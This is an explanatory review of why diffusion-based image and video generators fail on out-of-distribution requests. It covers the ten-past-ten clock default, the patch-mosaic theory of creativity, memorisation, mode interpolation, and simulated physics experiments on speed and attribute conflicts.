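# Out-of-distribution failure in generative image and video models

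## How do these models make pictures, and what lies outside their training data?

Image generators often draw a clock at ten past ten when the prompt specifies a different time. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 20 current models for images of three clocks reading 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in only 34% of the images.

Generative models learn from a large collection of images or videos and then produce new ones, usually from a written prompt. They do well on requests that resemble the training data but often fail on those that don't. They may return something familiar instead, distort the scene or show something physically impossible. Researchers call a request out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is improbable given the training data.

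Clocks showing 2:35 are common, but photographs of them may be scarce because watch and clock advertising has used 10:10 for decades. Cazzaniga finds it plausible that the generators learned to draw 10:10 from such photographs, though the study did not test this. When the prompt gave no time, 69% of the images from the 20 models showed 10:10 on all three dials. Writing the times in digits lowered that to 21%. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports the same default in a separate test with varied target times, where 48% of the images from Flux.2 and 47% of those from Gemini Nano Banana showed 10:10. However, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst correctly drew every clock time Cazzaniga requested.

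### Learning to remove noise

In their MIT course notes, *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, Holderrieth and Erives (2026) define generation as drawing a sample from a probability distribution. An image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and a video is a series of such lists. The data distribution gives every possible list a probability density, high for lists that look like photographs and very low for static. Nobody can write this distribution down, and developers have only a finite number of examples from it.

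Holderrieth and Erives name Nano Banana, FLUX and Veo 3 among the generators that rest on diffusion models or on flow matching, a closely related method. A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged pictures. Each training step takes a clean image x₀, draws a random noise pattern ε of the same size and mixes the two:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The mixture xₜ is almost the clean picture when αₜ is near 1 and almost pure noise when αₜ is near 0. The network receives xₜ and the noise level, and predicts the noise ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the actual noise, over many images and the full range of noise levels. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) notes that light noise preserves fine detail while heavy noise leaves only coarse structure. The same network therefore learns about both the layout of a scene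 and its texture.

A model that learns to predict the noise in an image also learns the score, which is the direction in which the noisy image should change to become more probable under the data. Formally, the score is the gradient of the log density, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ), where pₜ is the distribution of training images after noise of level t is added. *CFG-OEC* (2025) gives the best possible noise prediction as the score multiplied by −√(1 − αₜ).

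Suppose, for example, that the data are speeds that follow a bell curve centred on 2, with a variance of 0.25. The score at speed x is then (2 − x)/0.25. At a speed of 3 the score is −4, which points down towards 2. At 1.5 it is +2, which points up towards 2, and at 2 it is zero.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses Tweedie's formula to explain why following the score removes noise. One step of the right length along the score, followed by a rescaling, turns a noisy image into the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability. When the noise is heavy, many different images could have produced it, so their average is a blur. The model therefore generates an image in small steps. It starts from random noise, moves a little way towards the current estimate, and makes a new estimate from the slightly clearer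 result. The early steps set the overall layout, and the later ones fill in detail. Starting from different random noise gives a different image.

Because of this weighting, the model can favour common images even when the request is unusual. Suppose nine in ten clocks in the training data read 10:10. When a dial is so noisy that the hands could be anywhere, the model's estimate leans heavily towards 10:10 unless the prompt shifts the weighting towards another time.

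Training also has little effect on parts of the space of images, because it corrects the network only where noised copies of the training examples fall. Lai and colleagues point out that the noise helps by filling in sparse regions between clusters of data. Far from all the training examples, the network still outputs a direction, but training has done little to make that direction right. A model's training support is the region where examples occur often enough for the model to learn from them.

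### Compression, prompts and guidance

Running diffusion directly on pixels takes a lot of computation. Holderrieth and Shprints (2026), in *Latent Spaces, Neural network architectures*, count 1.8 million numbers in one colour image of 600 by 1,000 pixels, and a video at that size has as many in every frame. Developers therefore often run diffusion in the latent space of an autoencoder, as *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains. An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. The latent space is the space of these short lists. The diffusion model adds and removes noise there, and the decoder turns the result into pixels.

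Video models compress time as well as space. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) follows the design of OpenAI's video generator Sora. Its models cut the compressed video into spacetime patches, small blocks of the clip, and pass them as one sequence to a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. The transformer denoises the patches. Its attention mechanism lets every patch use information from every other, so the position of a ball near the start of a clip can affect where it appears near the end. The design doesn't specify that a ball is an object, or that it keeps its speed when nothing touches it, so the network has to learn any such regularity from the clips.

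Conditioning is the input that specifies what the model should make. To condition on the first frames of a video, Kang and colleagues put them at the start of an otherwise empty clip, add a mask that marks which frames are given, and feed both to the network together with the noise. Three frames are enough to determine a ball's speed. *Dreaming in Distribution* (Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) tested Wan-VACE, an open video model that also conditions on text. A separate text network converts the prompt into vectors, which the transformer uses through attention while it denoises. To make longer videos in these tests, Wan-VACE generated 40 frames at a time and took the last frames of each chunk as input for the next, a process called a rollout. Any mistake in one chunk becomes part of the input to the chunk after it.

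Developers strengthen the effect of the prompt with guidance. Lai and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, which splits the score for an image given a prompt c into two terms:

∇ log pₜ(xₜ | c) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log pₜ(c | xₜ)

The first term points towards likely images of any kind and the second towards images that fit the prompt. In a widely used version, classifier-free guidance, a single network learns to work with and without a prompt, because training replaces the prompt with an empty token ∅ in a fraction of the steps. During generation the network predicts the noise both ways, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

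ε̂ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + g · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

With the guidance scale g above 1, the picture moves further towards the prompt than the conditional prediction alone would take it.

Guidance can amplify only what the network has connected with the words. If "a clock at 2:35" and "a clock" lead to the same prediction for the hands, the difference in the formula points towards a clock with its hands in the usual position, and a larger g pushes harder in that direction. The results for three models in Cazzaniga's test would fit this explanation. MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Pro and Flux.2 Max drew only 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, gave it in digits or described the position of each hand. Yet when a drawn reference dial accompanied the text, MAI Image 2.5 got all three clocks right in nine images out of nine, so it could draw the hands in other positions. The experiment does not identify the mechanism,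 and commercial platforms may also process a prompt before the model receives it.

### A ball at various speeds

A request can fall outside the training data in several ways. For example, a video model might train on clips of a ball rolling across an empty floor, with a constant speed of 1 to 4 units in each clip, and then have to continue new clips from their first three frames.

A ball at speed 2.7 is in-distribution because it comes from the same range and mix of cases as the training clips, even if no clip had exactly that speed. If the training set had no clips with speeds between 2 and 3, a ball at 2.5 would test interpolation, because it lies between training cases. A ball at 6 would test extrapolation, because it lies beyond all of them. When two balls roll towards each other, each with its own speed, a test counts as interpolation if its pair of speeds lies inside the convex hull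 of the training cases, the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses every pair of speeds in the data. Kang and colleagues ran experiments of this type, and their models failed at speeds beyond the training range.

Even interpolation is not trivial, because pixel values don't directly represent speed. Averaging a clip of a slow ball and a clip of a fast one, pixel by pixel, gives two faint balls drifting apart. To produce one solid ball at a medium speed, a model must have formed some internal quantity that behaves like speed.

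If every red ball in training was slow and every blue ball fast, a fast red ball combines a colour and a speed that each appeared in training, but never together. Continuing a clip of that ball correctly requires combinatorial generalisation, which Kang and colleagues place between the in-distribution and OOD cases and consider more useful in practice than pure extrapolation. This report counts it as OOD because the combination is new to the model.

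On a real floor, the ball may hit a pebble, burst, roll under a sofa or run into a dog. Each of these events is rare in any collection of clips, but together such events make up much of what can happen to a ball. Researchers call them the long tail. A larger collection includes more of them, but many will still appear only once or not at all.

### Unusual input, unusual combination, unusual outcome

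An input can be unlike the training data even when the task is ordinary. *SolarWM* (2026) presents a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, in this case as a camera moves through it. The developers used two image generators to make first frames of a kind uncommon in the training data, with surreal geometry, odd mixtures of materials and dramatic lighting. Over ten seconds, the model largely kept each scene's style, palette and main elements, and filled in areas that the first frame had not shown. These are illustrative examples rather than a scored comparison, and only the first frames were unusual, since the camera made simple movements such as moving forward, turning and circling.

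With the clocks, by contrast, both wristwatches and the string "2:35" were familiar. The difficult part was the requested combination, a dial with its hands showing that time. In six images from Cazzaniga's pilot run, the model wrote the requested time on the dial or in a date window and left the hands at 10:10.

In other cases, the input and the request are both ordinary, and only the correct outcome is rare. Peddi and colleagues give the example of a child who runs along a pavement and starts to stumble. The correct continuation shows the child falling, but video models tend to continue with routine movement unless the prompt contains a warning. A filter for unusual inputs would probably accept this clip because almost everything in it is familiar.

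### When the training data are secret

Every definition above refers to the training data, but the makers of commercial models do not disclose their training data. An outsider can show that a model fails on a request but cannot look up how often anything similar occurred in training. A bad picture is not enough to prove that a request was OOD, because every failure would then count as OOD and the term would not explain why any of them happened.

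The problem also arises outside closed products. The first frames in *SolarWM* were uncommon in the developers' own collection, but the version of the model in those examples builds on Wan 2.2, an earlier video generator. Wan 2.2's training data may have included many surreal illustrations, which would have made the test easier than it looks.

One way around this problem is to train a model on data the researchers made themselves. Kang and colleagues used a physics simulator to produce between 30,000 and 3 million videos for each of their basic scenarios, with set ranges for quantities such as speed and size, so they knew whether a given speed lay outside the training range. They trained the diffusion models from scratch so that "uncontrollable pretraining data" could not influence the result. The autoencoder was pretrained, but they checked that it could compress and rebuild the simulated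 clips accurately, so it is an unlikely source of the errors. The setup was less realistic, however. The models had between 22 million and 456 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and produced 32-frame clips of simple shapes. Applying the results to a large commercial generator requires further argument.

Researchers can instead keep the large models and change the definition of OOD. Peddi and colleagues use the term for departures from "routine, everyday execution" and do not claim that such events are missing from anyone's training data. They assembled 1,487 clips of real accidents and mistakes, and annotators marked when each mishap became unavoidable. Researchers can use these clips to test current products on real scenes, but the cause of a failure is somewhat ambiguous. Falls and spills are popular on video sites, and a model may well have trained on thousands of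 them. If it still continues a stumble as a steady run, falls may have been too rare among its clips of people running, or the network may have missed the first signs of this one. A small model trained on known clips can help distinguish between these explanations, because researchers can add falls to its training set or leave them out.

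## Why do diffusion models produce new images instead of copies?

A diffusion model that predicted the noise in its training images as accurately as possible would generate only copies of those images. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) therefore argue in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that any originality in the output must come from failing to meet the training objective. Most such failures would produce blur or static, but real models produce new images that look right.

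### The exact score leads back to the training set

When the data are a finite training set, y₁ to y_N, the average of possible clean images that guides denoising runs over these images alone. Kamb and Ganguli give the resulting score, which in the notation used so far is

sₜ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · (√αₜ · yᵢ − x) / (1 − αₜ)

The weight wᵢ(x) is the probability that the noisy image x came from training image yᵢ:

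wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − √αₜ · yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − αₜ)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − √αₜ · yⱼ‖² / 2(1 − αₜ))

Every training image, scaled down by √αₜ, pulls x towards itself, and the nearest ones have the most weight. As x moves closer to one of them, that image gains weight. By the end of denoising, one image has nearly all the weight, and x becomes a copy of it.

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works through a case with one dimension and two training points, −1 and +1. Chen adds noise of variance t without shrinking the data, and the score simplifies to

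sₜ(x) = (tanh(x/t) − x) / t

Here tanh(x/t) is the weighted average of the two points. Suppose a sample is at x = 0.3. Under heavy noise (t = 1), the point +1 has 65% of the weight, so the average is 0.29 and the score is close to zero. At t = 0.1, the point +1 has 99.8% of the weight and the score is about +7, so the sample moves quickly upwards. Every sample above zero ends at +1, and every one below zero ends at −1.

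### Smoothing the score

As t shrinks, the exact score turns into something close to a jump. At t = 0.01 it climbs from −97 to +97 between x = −0.03 and x = 0.03. Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions than that. Chen trained small two-layer networks on this score with a penalty on large weights. They matched the exact score near the two training points but learned a gentler straight line across the middle. Between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, the smoothed score is approximately

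ŝₜ(x) = δ/(1 − δ) · x/t

where δ is smaller when the penalty is stronger. For the denoising process as a whole, Chen sets δ = κ√t, with κ a constant.

The smoothed score still points away from zero, but it is too weak to carry every sample to a training point before the noise level reaches zero. A sample at x in the middle stretch ends at x/(1 − δ). With κ = 1 and a start at t = 0.25, δ is 0.5. A sample at 0.3 then ends at 0.6, which is not in the training set, while a sample at 0.7 ends at +1. If the starting values are the two training points plus noise of variance 0.25, about 16% of the samples end between −1 and +1.

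Chen extends the analysis to training points that lie on a line in a high-dimensional space. Denoising returns samples to the line without collapsing them onto the training points. But photographs don't lie along a line, and averaging two faces pixel by pixel produces an image that looks like a double exposure. Smoothing can explain why a model doesn't copy, but the model has to make a more specific kind of error to produce a convincing new face.

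### A mosaic of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli trace that error to the design of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. The output at a pixel therefore depends only on a window of pixels around it, a property called locality. Because the same filters apply everywhere, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, which is called translation equivariance. A network with a small window cannot compute the exact score, because the weights in the formula depend on the whole image.

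Kamb and Ganguli derived the best score possible under the constraints of equivariance and locality. A model constrained only by equivariance can generate only shifted copies of its training images. With locality alone, the formula keeps its form, but each pixel gets its own set of weights, which depend on how closely the window around it matches the same window in each training image. Distant parts of the picture can therefore move towards different training images. When both constraints apply, a window can match a training patch from any position in any image, so the finished picture is a mosaic of these patches. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process converges, each pixel takes the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

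Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A model that uses the exact score can generate only those two images. A local model with a window of 3 by 3 pixels can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the window around it. For example, it can generate stripes two pixels wide, but not a lone black pixel on white. The number of these patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

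Two adjustments bring the theory closer to real networks. First, most convolutional networks pad the edges of an image with zeros, which gives them some information about position, so in the adjusted theory edge patches match only edge patches. Second, the window shrinks as denoising proceeds, to less than about 5 pixels in the late stages. The window size at each noise level is the only quantity Kamb and Ganguli fitted to the trained networks.

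The theory can then generate an image from the training set without training a network. Kamb and Ganguli gave the theory and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images using r², which is 1 when the prediction accounts for all the variation in the network's image. For the best model on each dataset, they report a median of 0.94 on MNIST, 0.96 on CelebA, and 0.94 to 0.95 on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. They also report separate results for two common convolutional designs, the ResNet and the U-Net, and these values are somewhat lower in several cases.

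| Dataset | Median r², ResNet | Median r², U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The U-Net figure for faces comes from the version of the theory that assumes locality but not equivariance. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places across CelebA, and a U-Net's largest possible window covers the whole image, so the network can use position.

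The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Models trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the theory gave the same errors from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli attribute these errors to the small window of surrounding pixels used to compute each part of the image late in denoising. A leg can form in one place regardless of how many legs are forming outside that window. Earlier steps can coordinate distant regions to some extent. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, found that in simple convolutional models the statistical dependence between two separate points grows gradually, as a theory of Brownian motion predicts.

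### Models with attention, and the role of the data

Many generators use attention, which connects distant parts of an image directly, breaking the assumption of locality. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their theory with a U-Net that included attention layers, on 100 images in the style of CIFAR10, the median r² fell to 0.77. The exact score, which can only produce training images, reached 0.48 on the same test, so the mosaic explains a good part of the result but far from all of it. In the largest group of cases, the network's picture looked like a coherent object cut out of the predicted mosaic, often against a smoother background. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to models that denoise discrete symbols, but it too leaves attention to later work. The theory therefore doesn't directly cover current generators that combine transformers, text prompts and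 compressed latent spaces.

Still, the cause seems to be more general than convolution. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) collects earlier findings that separately trained diffusion models often turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. This happens across different architectures and even when the models are trained on disjoint parts of a dataset, in which case a shared image cannot be a copy from both training sets. Niedoba and colleagues also improved the patch-based predictions by replacing hard-edged patches with graded ones, in which a pixel's influence can vary within the patch.

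This shared behaviour may come from the data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs vary together, so a network could learn to rely on nearby pixels whatever its design. Lukoianov and colleagues took this view in 2025 and derived their patches from the covariance of the training images. Levine and Weiss argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) that neither the data nor locality sufficiently explains the behaviour. They trained several slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces from CelebA and started each from the same noise. A standard U-Net, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, produced fairly realistic new faces. With four shrinking stages, the window was larger and most of the output was copies, while with two stages the faces were badly distorted.

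All these networks had the same data, so the differences must come from their design. Other parts of the design mattered besides window size. A version with fewer channels had the same window as the standard network but produced faces without sharp detail. Another version, which wrapped the image around at its edges, put features in the wrong places. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when the errors its architecture tends to produce suit the images it has to generate. The small training set probably makes these contrasts sharper than they would be in a large generator.

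### Where training supplies examples

*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim et al., 2025) examines where a network departs from the exact score. Most of its experiments use transformers that generate ImageNet photographs in a latent space of 4,096 numbers, a setup closer to that of current generators.

In so many dimensions, random noise has a nearly constant length. A list of 4,096 standard normal values, for example, almost always has a length between 62 and 66. At any given noise level, the noisy versions of a training image therefore lie in a thin shell around the scaled-down image. On the scale used by Song and colleagues, where 0 is a clean image and 1 is pure noise, the shells around different images hardly overlap at levels up to 0.8. Inside a shell, the exact score points to the image at its centre. Almost no training examples fall outside the shells.

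Song and colleagues followed samples from SiT-XL, a pretrained transformer, and found that after a few denoising steps they moved outside the shells in which the network was trained. From then on, the result depends on how the network extends what it learned inside the shells. Song and colleagues call this extrapolation, but the word refers to the noisy intermediate images, and the finished picture can still be in-distribution.

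Song and colleagues then compared four sizes of the transformer. Larger models came closer to the exact score inside the shells and departed further from it outside, a pattern they call selective underfitting. In another test, they added noise to 200 training images and had SiT-XL remove it. Below a noise level of 0.8, denoising consistently recovered the original image. For light noise this is weak evidence of memorisation, since any good denoiser would also restore an image it had never seen. Recovery at 0.75 is stronger evidence, because the mixture is three parts noise to one part image.

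In *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025) provide separate evidence that a diffusion model retains some information about its training images. The noise it predicts tends to be smaller for a training image than for a comparable unseen one, and they used this difference to identify training images.

The strongest evidence for selective underfitting comes from an experiment that changed only where the network received its training signal. Song and colleagues always trained the models to match the exact score for the same 100,000 ImageNet images. When the noisy inputs also came from those images, as in normal training, the models produced new pictures. When the researchers drew the noisy inputs from larger and larger parts of ImageNet, up to the full 1.28 million images, the models increasingly copied the 100,000. This happened with both a transformer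 and a U-Net, so the ability to make new images depended on leaving gaps in the training signal.

Song and colleagues do not explain why networks fill these gaps so well. Architecture also appears to matter. At the same accuracy inside the shells, networks with more convolution produced better images than transformers. Transformers reached that accuracy with much less computation, which helps explain why developers prefer them for large models.

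These gaps also affect how a model follows instructions. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without a condition. Inside the shells, the exact scores with and without the condition are almost identical at most noise levels, because both point to the same nearby image. Yet Song and colleagues found that the learned scores differ clearly during generation. This suggests that guidance relies largely on behaviour that training never directly corrected, although their models took class labels instead of written prompts.

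### Good images come before copies

Even a network that can memorise its training set takes time to do so. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. At various points in training, they generated 10,000 images and checked their quality and originality. They counted an image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

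With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces were in the training set. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image. That would be 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000, so a larger dataset leaves a longer period in which the model makes good new images. At that rate, a model trained on fewer than about 330 faces would start copying before image quality levelled off.

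Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying begins later with larger training sets, even when each image is repeated as often as in a smaller set. They kept repetition equal by using the whole training set in every step and comparing runs after the same number of steps. They attribute the delay to the shape of the exact score, which has a smooth part that would be much the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part that depends on the particular images in the set. Networks learn smooth functions first. Chen's straight line across the middle is a one-dimensional version of what a network learns before it fits the jagged part.

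Wider networks produced good images sooner, but also started copying sooner. A network with enough training data for its size cannot fit the jagged part, however long it trains. The tests covered only networks with 1 to 16 million parameters and used a simpler optimiser than most developers do, although Bonnaire and colleagues saw the same order of events with the common optimiser Adam on synthetic data. They also cite earlier studies in which large generators, including Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, reproduced some of their training images. So large models can also copy, even if most of their output is new.

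### How smoothing produces impossible objects

A smoothed score leads the model to generate samples between training examples, even where none belong. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) used this effect to explain some of the strange objects that image generators of the time produced. A mode is a cluster in the data, and mode interpolation means generating samples between two clusters, where the data distribution has almost no probability.

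Aithal and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million samples it generated fell in the gaps between clusters, where there were no training numbers. Such samples became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps or a wider gap between clusters. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters in a grid, samples in the gaps appeared only between nearest-neighbour clusters. The researchers knew the true distribution, so they could also replace the network with the true score. The samples in the gaps then disappeared, which shows that the network's smooth approximation of the score caused them.

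Aithal and colleagues next used training images with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared at most once per image, with a probability of one half. Around 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice. Averaging pixels cannot explain this, because both shapes were solid. When the researchers mapped the network's internal activations in two dimensions, images with two squares lay between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. This is consistent with interpolation inside the network, although two-dimensional maps of this kind can distort distances.

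In the last experiment, a model trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The hands in the training photographs were large and fully visible, which rules out one common explanation here, that hands in ordinary photographs are small and often partly hidden. The link to mode interpolation is less certain than in the numerical tests, because nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands. Locality could also produce these errors, as it does with three-legged trousers, and the two explanations are compatible.

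### New arrangements of known parts

These mechanisms mostly allow new arrangements of familiar parts. In the mosaic theory, every pixel of a finished image comes from some training patch, so a model trained on one black and one white image can draw a great many patterns but never a grey pixel. Smoothing adds intermediate values, but in Chen's example they stay within the training data's range of −1 to +1.

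Neither mechanism ensures that the whole picture is correct. A pair of trousers with three legs can match the training patches closely at every point, because the mistake is in the number of legs. A clock showing 2:35 must have its minute hand on the 7 and its hour hand a little more than halfway from 2 to 3. A purely local model could draw each hand well and still combine positions that never occur together on a working clock. Attention can connect the two hands, but the network still has to learn from its training images which positions go together.

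## What does a video model do when speed or size goes beyond its training range?

Rearranging familiar parts does not help when a request contains a value that no training example had, such as a speed higher than that of any ball in the data. A model that had learned the law of inertia would keep the ball moving at that speed. Kang and colleagues trained video models on up to 3 million simulated clips and found that the models did not do this. The ball's speed was almost exactly right within the training range, but the error was about 35 times as large beyond it.

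### Three laws in a simulated world

The clips come from Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine. Each shows 3.2 seconds of motion in a world measuring 10 by 10 units. Kang and colleagues chose three scenarios in which the opening frames determine the rest of the motion. In uniform motion, one ball crosses the scene at a constant speed. In the parabola scenario, a ball starts with a horizontal speed and falls under constant gravity. In the collision scenario, two balls of different sizes move towards each other and bounce apart without losing energy.

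Collisions are the most demanding of these, because the speeds afterwards depend on the speeds and masses of both balls. If the masses are m₁ and m₂ and the starting velocities v₁ and v₂, the first ball leaves with velocity

v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂) · v₁ + 2m₂ · v₂] / (m₁ + m₂)

All the balls have the same density, so a model can infer mass from size. In two dimensions, a ball with twice the radius has four times the mass. If the larger ball moves right at 2 and the smaller one moves left at 3, the larger ball stops and the smaller one rebounds to the right at 5.

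In the training clips, the balls had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds of 1 to 4. The out-of-distribution tests used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, and speeds of up to 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6.0. Some tests changed only the size, some only the speed and some both. The in-range tests used new clips from the same range as the training set.

To score a clip, Kang and colleagues located each ball by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels, and calculated its velocity from the change in position between frames. The error for a clip is

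e = (1 / N|T|) · Σᵢ Σₜ |vᵢₜ − v̂ᵢₜ|

where N is the number of balls, T is the set of usable frames, vᵢₜ is the measured velocity of ball i at time t and v̂ᵢₜ is its velocity in the simulator. Usable frames are those with every ball fully in view and, for collisions, only those after the impact. Pixel measurements are not exact, so even the simulator's own clips of uniform motion have an error of 0.010.

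### More data from the same range

A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips of uniform motion, had an error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the measurement limit. The smallest model, trained on 30,000 clips, had an error of 0.022. Beyond the training range, the large model's error rose to 0.427. A constant speed error of that size would put a ball more than one unit out of place by the end of the clip. Faster balls would produce somewhat larger errors in any case, but the highest test speed was only one and a half times the highest training speed, so this probably doesn't explain the increase.

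Neither more clips nor more parameters brought steady improvement. The table shows the error for uniform motion beyond the training range. The middle row comes from Kang and colleagues. The other two come from *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025), which compares its method with Kang and colleagues' models.

| Model size | 30,000 clips | 300,000 clips | 3 million clips |
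|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 million parameters | 0.435 | 0.293 | 0.288 |
| 89.5 million parameters | 0.433 | 0.328 | 0.358 |
| 310 million parameters | 0.378 | 0.385 | 0.427 |

With more data, the smallest model improved, but the largest of the three got worse. Kang and colleagues also trained a model with 456 million parameters on the 3 million clips, and it did no better. In collisions, however, more data reduced the 310-million-parameter model's error beyond the range from 0.270 to 0.161, which was still about ten times its error within the range.

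The extra clips probably helped so little because they all came from the same range of speeds. Three million clips cover speeds between 1 and 4 more densely than 30,000 do, but they still include no ball launched at 5. The rules "keep the speed" and "keep the speed, but stay between 1 and 4" fit every training clip equally well, so the result at speed 5 depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Gaps in the training range

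Kang and colleagues removed speeds from the middle of the training range to see how close the training cases have to be to the test cases. They trained a model on clips with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, then gave it opening frames with speeds in between. In the frames the model generated, the ball tended to speed up or slow down until it moved like a ball from the training set. The model failed many of these tests even though they required only interpolation.

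When the gap in training speeds was narrower, the model continued most of the missing speeds correctly. Adding some of the missing speeds back to the training set also helped. Every training set had 200,000 clips, so the spread of the examples mattered, not just their number. Aithal and colleagues also found fewer samples in wider gaps, but samples in the gap were errors in their study, while here they would have been correct.

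In the collision scenario, the researchers varied the starting speeds of both balls and left one or more square regions of speed pairs out of the training set. The error was close to that for familiar pairs when a missing square lay inside the convex hull of the training pairs, but it was large for pairs outside the hull.

The physics is no harder outside the hull. For two given balls, the formula above is a weighted sum of the starting velocities, with the same weights at every speed, so a model that had learned it could apply it anywhere. The models seem instead to have learned what happens in one region of speeds, well enough to interpolate within that region but not to extrapolate beyond it.

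### Slow balls that turn round

Another experiment shows what the models do instead of applying the rule. Kang and colleagues trained two models on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and tested them on balls moving at 1.0 to 2.5. One model was trained only on clips of balls moving left to right, while the other was also trained on mirrored clips, in which the balls moved right to left.

The model trained without mirrored clips kept slow balls moving to the right but tended to make them too fast. The model trained with mirrored clips sometimes reversed a slow ball's direction right after the opening frames. No training clip contained such a reversal, so the model had joined the given opening to a continuation from a different kind of clip rather than copying a whole video.

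Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalisation, which means imitating the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Earlier research described similar behaviour in language models doing arithmetic. On this account, the mirrored clips are misleading examples that the model sometimes matches to a slow ball.

The account does not specify what "closest" means. If it means closest in velocity, a ball moving right at 1 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so the ball should never reverse direction. If it means closest in pixels, the match is less clear, because a ball at speed 1 moves only 0.2 units during the three opening frames, less than a third of the smallest training radius. The model may therefore have had only weak evidence of the direction, although the experiment did not test this.

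### Colour, size, speed and shape

If a model imitates similar training cases, its output should depend on which similarities count most. Kang and colleagues tested this by training models on objects in which two attributes always went together, then testing them with the pairings swapped. For example, one model was trained only on red balls and blue squares. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, it immediately turned into a blue square, and a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases.

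The model also changed an object's shape when shape conflicted with size or speed. After training on small red balls and large blue ones, it kept the colour of all 202 test balls and changed their size. It changed speed when speed conflicted with colour or size. The attributes therefore rank colour, size, speed, shape, from most to least likely to stay the same. Kang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why video generators often fail to preserve an object's shape.

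The order is less strict when the training data cover more values. In the test with 202 balls, size could take only two values, 0.7 and 1.4. With a continuous range of sizes, the model kept unusual pairs of colour and size mostly intact, changing size only slightly. It also combined new pairs of size and speed well, except near the extremes. Colour still had a strong effect on speed. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, the model made slow blue balls move much faster than in their opening frames. When Kang and colleagues repeated the colour tests with only red balls, the predictions stayed accurate, which suggests that the conflict between attributes caused the changes.

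The order may reflect how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball alters nearly every pixel inside it, while turning it into a square alters mainly the corners. Kang and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the square with a ring, because turning a ring into a ball means filling in the hole, which changes many more pixels. In this test a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring, so the model no longer always preserved colour over shape. The order therefore does not hold for every object. It was the same, however, when the researchers repeated three of the comparisons with a different autoencoder, taken from the video generator CogVideo.

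### New combinations of familiar objects

The models did much better when every object was familiar and only the combination was new. For this test, Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a simulator in which objects fall, collide and roll. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other object types, including jars, bars and grey balls. Each of the 70 possible combinations of four types formed a template. The researchers reserved 10 templates for testing and generated 100,000 clips for each training template, with varied sizes and positions.

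Ten people watched the generated clips and judged, on first impression, whether the motion obeyed the laws of physics. The table shows the average share of clips they considered implausible.

| Model size | Training templates | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
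| 89.5 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

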